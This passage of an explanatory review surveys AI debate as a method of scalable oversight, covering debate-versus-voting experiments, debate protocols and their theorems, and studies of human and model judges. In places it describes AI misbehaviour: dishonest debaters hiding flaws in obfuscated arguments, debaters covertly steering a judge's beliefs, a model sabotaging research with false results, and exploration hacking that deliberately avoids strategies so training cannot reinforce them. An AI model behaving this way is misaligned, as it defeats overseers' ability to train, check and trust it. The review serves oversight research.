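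Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 cases, lost in six and tied in one. Its average lead was 0.3 points overall and 1.2 points on the four tests of judging. Gemini, the strongest of the four models, did better with debate on all six tests. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. By a rough calculation, only three exceed two standard errors: Gemini's gain on LLMBar and the losses of Qwen and Llama on BIG-Bench.

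The vote used the same kind of judges as the debate, but far less computation. By the earlier formula for agents that reread the whole discussion, seven judges debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 50 judges voting independently, even if the verdict makes up only a fifth of the tokens in each independent call. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a larger vote would have done as well as the debate.

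Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats the first-round vote under certain assumptions. At least one judge must start from the right understanding of the task, and that understanding must make both the task and the right answer more likely than any other understanding does. The judges' responses must also be independent given the understanding they are working from. This assumption fails if judges copy one another. The six losses in the table show that the conclusion does not always hold in practice.

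In the same experiment, the number of judges who were right at first on JudgeBench varied widely across panels, from none to all seven. After two exchanges, most panels had either all seven judges right or none. Final accuracy was between 57% and 68%, so if nearly every panel had become unanimous, roughly a third or more of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

To save computation, Hu and colleagues count how many judges are right on each question in the test, fit a curve with two humps to the distribution of those counts, and stop the debates once the curve has barely moved for two rounds in a row. This ended the debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. But the method needs an answer key to count the right verdicts, and it detects only that the verdicts have stopped changing, which can happen even when all seven judges are wrong.

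### Looking for errors together

A more direct test of checking is to give agents a finished response and ask whether it contains a mistake. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this with responses from GPT-4 in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, later retitled *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* In one task, GPT-4 had written a maths problem to meet a list of requirements. In the others, it had checked claims against evidence or decided whether a question could be answered.

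Two models each give a verdict, and if they agree, that verdict stands. If they disagree, they debate and a judge decides. In the collaborative version, each debater tries to add what the other missed, supports its claims with quotations that a program checks against the source, names a way its own claim might be wrong, and states its confidence. The judge is the same model as the first debater, so the experiment does not test whether debate helps a weaker judge.

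The researchers compared this with competitive debate, in which each side tries to win, and with consensus debate in the style of Du and colleagues. They used the F2 score, 5PR/(4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of errors caught. Like the F1 score used to calculate macro-F1, it combines the two, but it gives more weight to recall. The table shows averages over the three tasks.

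| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Vote | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2% | 81.5% | 56.4% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2% | 70.1% | 34.0% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 24.9% | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% | 79.0% | 57.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |

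Collaborative debate beat the vote for every pair, but a vote between two models is a weak baseline because it ties whenever they disagree. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled each model up to 14 times. This larger vote levelled off at an F2 of about 82%, below collaborative debate. Repeated sampling from either model alone also did worse than debate at equal token counts, about 14,700. This is one of the few experiments in which discussion beat a vote that used the same models and at least as many calls.

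Collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama first beat the better single model by about 4 points, but the lead shrank to about 2.5 in ten repeat runs with more random sampling. In those runs, collaborative debate scored 83.5%, consensus debate 82.1% and the better single model 81.0%. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral, collaborative debate scored 79.4%, below GPT-4o-mini alone.

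The F2 score also makes the results look better than they are. On the maths task, the first pair in the table had an F1 of 78.4% and an F2 of 90.1%. Those scores imply that the judge caught every error (100% recall), but that more than a third of the responses it flagged had no errors (64% precision). If 62% of all responses contained errors, a judge that flagged every response would have an F1 of 76.5% and an F2 of 89.1%. The pair's averages over the three tasks were 76.3% for F1 and 86.3% for F2. People scored 92.0% on F1 and 89.4% on F2, so F2 barely distinguishes careful human checking from flagging everything.

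This also affects the comparison with voting, because a majority vote flags a response only if most of the verdicts do, while F2 favors a lower threshold. The comparison would be fairer if the experimenter used separate data to choose how many verdicts are needed to flag a response.

Competitive debaters misread the task requirements, made overconfident claims and drew the judge into side issues. An independent rater found that competitive transcripts had the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence, while collaborative transcripts had the largest share of supported claims. Replacing the judge changed the average F2 score by 22.9 points in competitive debates and by only 0.03 in collaborative ones.

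When consensus debaters disagreed at first, how they settled the dispute was largely unrelated to which of them was right. Chen and colleagues attribute this to debaters dropping their objections, since an objection may be the best clue that a response contains an error.

A correct verdict may rest on a mistaken reason. For example, a judge can correctly say that a maths problem breaks the requirements but name a requirement that the problem meets. Chen and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations and found a closer match after collaborative debate. Someone who has to repair a response, and not just reject it, needs an accurate explanation.

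### What to record besides the answer

A unanimous final answer is a sign that the discussion has finished. How strongly it suggests that the answer is right depends on the agents' initial answers. If five agents all gave the same answer independently, their agreement is real evidence, though weakened by any misconceptions they share. If they were initially split three to two, the evidence is that split plus whatever the arguments added, and the user has to read the arguments to judge how much they added.

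The first-round answers are therefore worth keeping. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, a vote on them was far better calibrated than the final vote. It is also useful to log which agents changed their answers, and whether each one named a specific mistake or only deferred to the others. The log should include the stopping rule too, because a debate that runs until everyone agrees will tend to end in agreement.

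A user can estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong by running the panel on questions with known answers. If 10 of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is about 10%, with a standard error of three percentage points. The rate applies only to similar questions and to the same models, prompts and number of rounds. Measuring it separately for panels that agreed from the start and panels that came to agree would show how reliable agreement reached through discussion is.

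## How is a debate before a judge supposed to keep a stronger model honest?

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater can win only if its opponent loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Multi-agent debate, by contrast, doesn't penalise agents for agreeing on a wrong answer.

1. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
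2. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

The judge sees only the debate and any small piece of evidence a debater reveals, such as part of a web page. The debates are mainly for training, and afterwards the model can answer questions without debating.

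None of these rules rewards honesty directly. But if lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the proposal assumes, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy win. The best strategy for both debaters is then to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable claim

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side has a reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debaters follow a single line of argument. If the first debater switched to Hawaii, it would lose, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

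Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, in which each step halves the disputed range. Suppose a proposer says there are seven primes up to 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The proposer has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong. The critic picks a wrong one, and the proposer splits that range again.

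| Proposer's claims | True counts | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge only has to check that the claims add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes 20 steps, and for a billion it takes 30. If the proposer had said six and given true counts throughout, every challenge would have failed.

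### What an easy check can settle

To show how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. The program alone can solve the class of problems called P. If one model proposes solutions for the program to check, the pair can solve the class NP, which includes large sudoku puzzles.

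Adding a critic extends this further. The proposer now needs a statement x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y the critic gives. With more turns, the condition for the proposer to win becomes

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = 1,

where q is the question, ∃ means "there is a statement" and ∀ means "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and computer scientists believe that many of them are far harder than anything in NP.

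The theorem assumes that the judge applies H without error and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Under those assumptions, a false answer always has a refutation and the critic always finds it. Experiments are needed to show whether lies are harder to defend than to refute with real models and people. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject arguments against what they already believe. They also worried that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, so that one could go back to lying and win for a while.

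"AI Safety via Debate" included a small test on handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier was 59.4% accurate when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose the six pixels. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the lying debater did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate Update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported tests of the game with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

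A standard example uses a number N that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that N is not prime, but no publicly known method finds the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The proposer nevertheless claims that N is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of those ten claims is false, but the critic can't tell which. If the proposer keeps splitting whichever range the critic picks in the same way, a critic that guesses has a one in a million chance that its range still contains the factor after six splits.

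The judge can't side with a critic who only says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a critic could say that about any long argument, including a sound one. In this example, the critic could show the judge the result of the quick test if the rules allowed it, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that the critic has unlimited computing power and could therefore factor N. For real models, a lie may be much easier to construct than to refute.

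### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making the proposer write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. The critic then points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find the error by going through the argument, which takes only slightly more work than producing it.

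In this protocol, the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a model could draft an entire legal contract, and a human rater would need to read only a fixed number of sentences to provide the training signal.

People do not always agree, so the protocol also covers uncertain judgements. Suppose the proposer is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one for a clear flaw in its methods. It must also estimate what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

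This version works only if small errors in predicting people's judgements do not add up to a large change in the conclusion. In the proof, a number K measures this sensitivity, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². Even when K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of a single disputed step. Proofs like this often use much larger constants than necessary, so this figure is not a practical estimate of human effort.

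The protocol also requires an argument that is short enough to write out and that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable version can be too long even for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. The debaters then have to go back to splitting claims into smaller ones, which again allows a flaw to go undetected.

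### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. They first released the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low.

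At every level, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its previous estimate in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the opposite direction. At the last level, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides its argument into five subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can identify the false one. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each an 80% chance of being true. If the prover disputes one of these estimates as too low and the judge checks that subclaim, the prover gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 one time in five, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would have to predict which subclaim is false more accurately than the estimator can.

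Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about incentives. An honest prover that knows the answers to its subclaims, and has a suitable way of dividing the argument, can earn at least a known positive score on average against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average score with only moderately more computation. The judge may still get individual questions wrong. The extra computation is moderate only when each step has few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 32,768 for five and over a billion for ten.

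### Stability, and true arguments that lose

The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the claim is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

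A mathematical proof is much less stable, because one wrong step invalidates it. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail. In that case ρ is 100. An estimator could therefore reject a sound proof while misjudging each step by only one percentage point, and an honest prover would have almost no error to show at any single step. The protocol cannot distinguish such a proof from an argument with a hidden flaw, so it rejects both.

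Allowing a larger ρ would let more true arguments through but weaken the training signal. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With six levels, that is 64 debates for ρ = 2 and 15,625 for ρ = 5.

An honest prover needs only one stable way to divide its argument, and training would encourage it to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims with a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for the rest.

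### How little must the judge read?

In the earlier comparisons of debate with voting, the main resource to conserve was tokens. Here it is the judge's attention, and the debaters may do a lot of extra computation to save it.

| Protocol | Work for an honest debater | What the judge checks | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 game | Possibly exponential | The end of one line of argument | Perfect play |
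| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial, against any opponent | One disputed step | A full argument that people could check |
| Prover-estimator debate | Moderately more than a dishonest prover | One claim at the lowest level | A stable argument whose parts the prover can answer |

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort by how many bits of the question and the debate the judge must read. They treat the judge's procedure as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the number of one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs. For s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

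Their main theorem is that, for an input of n bits, debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems solvable in polynomial space with the help of a fixed reference sheet, of polynomial size, for each input length. In theory, then, debate loses no power when the judge reads so little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs to check only around 20 bits for a million-bit input. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input, because a judge who reads fewer than 20 bits can't reach all million positions. More complicated procedures take somewhat more, such as 63 bits if the judge's circuit had 10¹⁸ gates.

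The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because the theorem's judge looks up the output of a logic gate, while a person may need a day to understand one disputed claim about an experiment.

### A correct verdict can hide another aim

Even if the verdict is right, the debaters may influence what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict but gets a one-sided account of the cause, which nobody debated.

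They studied this in doubly-efficient debate, where the proposer estimates a probability at every step. The proposer shifts each estimate up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden fact. If Δ is small enough, this hardly changes the proposer's chance of winning. But the information about the hidden fact grows in proportion to Δ²T over T steps, so a long enough debate reveals a substantial part of it.

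This can take a very long debate. With K = 1, the proof that the verdict is unaffected covers only shifts below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about six million steps. The result shows that hidden influence is possible even when correct verdicts are guaranteed, but it gives little indication of how much influence a short debate in ordinary language would allow.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic challenge a consistent bias over many steps as well as a single bad estimate. Checking 100 steps together can detect a bias about ten times smaller than checking one can. This also gives the judge more work, and it blocks only this method of passing on information.

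### Winning strategies that training may not find

The theorems above show that good strategies exist, but a model still has to learn them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides. After each debate, the debaters see the verdict but never the true answer.

In one of their examples, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question every time. The proposer chooses between two arguments. One makes the judge give the right answer whatever the critic says, and the other makes the judge repeat the critic's answer. If the critic always agrees with the proposer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument wins every debate and has no reason to change. A proposer that starts at random makes these choices a quarter of the time.

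Such a seemingly useless critic is optimal if the goal is to minimise losses in the worst case. Every critic loses every debate against a proposer that is always right and argues perfectly, so all critics have the same worst case. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that a critic could have avoided. In this example, this limits the expected number of wrong answers to 1.5.

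The new standard does not solve the problem in general. In another example, opposed debaters that meet it can still be wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues constructed these cases to show that competition can fail, so the cases are not evidence of how often it fails in practice.

The judge's mistakes may matter more. Lechner and colleagues prove that if debaters would make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes when k is large. A judge that is usually right may therefore cause many more mistakes than its error rate would lead us to expect.

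### What would a safety case still need?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to establish four claims.

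1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well is honest in all but a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share from growing too large.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim, and only if human judgements are reliable enough on the relevant questions. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the sketch to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases.

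The first claim fails if the model avoids trying strategies that would score well, such as a strong counterargument, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking.

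The fourth claim requires that a small number of decisions can't do serious damage before the developer can retrain the model. An error rate of 0.1% still means about ten bad decisions in 10,000, and in some settings one would be too many. In the sketch, one copy of the model advises researchers but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and the developer then resets the data centre.

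Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases about alignment tend to justify a system once it is built, while safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which begins with how the developer trains the model and requires training to continue while the model is in use.

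## Does hearing a debate make a weaker judge more accurate?

Debate has improved judges' accuracy most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped less, and often not at all. In the experiments below, researchers prompted models or recruited people to argue, without training them to win, and measured how often a judge reached the right verdict.

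### Stories the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first ran the test with people in every role. It used hard questions about science-fiction stories of about 6,000 tokens, taken from QuALITY, a reading test on long texts. In each debate, two debaters could read the story and argued for different answers. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The quotations could reveal about 2% of the story each round.

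Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between human experts and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate was no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear gain from model debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a model picked the most persuasive one.

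| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy, and more persuasive consultants lowered it. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

These gains may come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. Suppose the question is why a captain turned the ship around, and one sentence of the story gives the reason. The honest debater only has to quote that sentence, and the judge can answer by reading it, without having to find a flaw in either debater's reasoning.

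Khan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their model judge was more accurate when the debaters could submit only quotations than when they could also argue, and it was least accurate with arguments alone. They point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

Opposition still helped, because a lone expert can leave out a passage that weakens their case. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. This kind of debate could help someone who has no time to read a long record. The findings are weaker evidence that debate would help a judge who has read the whole record and can't follow it, which is the harder problem in supervising a stronger model.

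### Judges who see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same material. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of different strength acted as judges.

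Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest were also more accurate after a debate than when they answered unaided. But every judge, even the weakest, was most accurate when it could read the article itself instead of relying on the arguments of two stronger models.

On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made judges little or no more accurate than answering unaided. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

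Debate's win over consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Let t be the chance that the judge believes the consultant when the consultant is right, and f the chance that the judge believes the consultant when the consultant is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then (t + 1 − f)/2. If the consultant is equally convincing either way, t equals f and the judge scores 50%, no matter how often a real adviser would be right.

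Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. On text tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would also score 84%. The judges nearly always agreed, about as often when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, they caught far more wrong answers but rejected somewhat more right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher, but a judge that catches errors is more useful for training, where accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one.

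### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed the requirement that debaters disagree. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic running on the same model decides whether it agrees. Both then speak for two rounds. A weaker judge, who also sees the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

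The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is right if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it exactly to a new one. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last column gives the share of right verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first in consultancy and then in debate.

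| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

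The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt. The last two pairs show no detectable effect, though the samples were large enough to reveal a gain of about three to five points.

Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's scores on right and wrong solutions, can favour a judge that gives both verdicts about equally often. Suppose 60% of the solutions are right and two judges guess at random. The judge that accepts half of the solutions scores 49, while the one that accepts 90% scores 44. Consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, so part of debate's lead might come from this bias in the metric.

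Stricter judging can't account for most of the gain in accuracy. A judge that only became stricter would accept fewer wrong solutions and fewer correct ones. In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones barely changed. The critics gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule.

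When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposer's solution, it had the opposite weakness and rejected many correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening verdict raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for incorrect ones.

### A better critic, and a judge who checks

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic scored about the same as the judge did when working from the solution alone, slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair and 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair.

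This advantage is different from being better at solving problems. In every pair, the debater solved more problems than the judge and was better at recognising solutions than at producing them, but neither fact predicted which pairs would gain. A debater can be much better at checking solutions than at producing them and still be no help to a judge that checks equally well.

The judge also has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to test, as judges in the successful pairs did. The other two judges often just reported what the critic had said, and they checked less once a critic was present. With the critic's opening alone, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in only 16% of its correct verdicts. Since both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, the experiment can't show which matters more.

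Elasky and colleagues also had a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, evaluate the large Qwen debates. The simpler judge prompt dropped instructions such as treating the proposer's defence as biased. The speeches were the same for every judge and prompt, and the scores in the table are macro-F1.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
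| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

With the original prompt, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the judge was stronger, because the judge's score without a critic rose while its score with debate stayed near 84.

A likely reason for the plateau is that the judge could do about as well as the critic but no better. In all three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic finished within three points of the critic's score. These scores don't show how much the judge contributed. If a critic is right about 85 of 100 solutions, a judge who copies its verdicts also gets 85 right. A more independent judge who corrects 7 of the critic's 15 mistakes, but wrongly overrules it on 10 of the other 85, gets 82 right.

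If the judge does no better than the critic, a developer could use the critic's verdicts directly. A judge is needed because the critic may not be trustworthy. Elasky and colleagues' critics could give their own verdicts and had no incentive to mislead, so the judges were not tested with untrustworthy critics.

### Are the rebuttals worth having?

Elasky and colleagues then removed the speeches, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's initial verdict on it. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as before 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not change significantly. In the large Qwen pair, it was 84.6 without the speeches and 83.3 with them. One independent critique therefore gave almost all the benefit of the debate with less text to generate.

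A second consultant did not help as the critic did. When two models each wrote and defended a solution, macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points in the large Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points in the small one. The gain on code therefore required an independent check, which a second model defending its own solution did not provide.

Extra rounds also added little in the earlier experiments. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. These results show that free-form rebuttals add little, but they do not test the theory, in which later turns should be valuable because they narrow a dispute to one claim that the judge can check. In these experiments the judge read the whole transcript, and no rule forced the debaters to keep narrowing the dispute.

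### People did better than most models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical topics. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic.

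Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and did not change significantly in the consultancy group (51.3% to 48.8%). The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, so its final score has a standard error of about five points and is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve.

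Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their results strengthen the case. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, although neither rise was significant on its own. If we pool the three groups, using group sizes inferred from the percentages, accuracy rises from about 48% to 59%. The gain is about ten points instead of sixteen, and the final score is clearly better than guessing.

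Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's accuracy further, but combining their separate verdicts did. A vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3% accuracy. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for human judges on claims about COVID-19. Across 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, people were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%.

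A persuasive style can also influence human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. A persuasive style moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers gave this style sometimes to the right side and sometimes to the wrong one. They kept only speeches that had swayed at least one model judge, so a typical attempt at persuasion might have less effect.

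Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges. The table shows accuracy when the experimenters did not instruct the model to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

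Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant. Most of the models already had the facts, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer. Most also ended far more accurate than the people did, so these results don't show that people are better judges.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told the models to start from a true or a false belief about the topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, gains close to the human average. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. But a model that keeps its assigned false belief may be stubborn or may just be following its instructions, and this test can't distinguish the two.

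Carro and colleagues also let panels of model judges talk after the debate. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models and personas. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, much like the agents in multi-agent debate.

### Experts who cooperate

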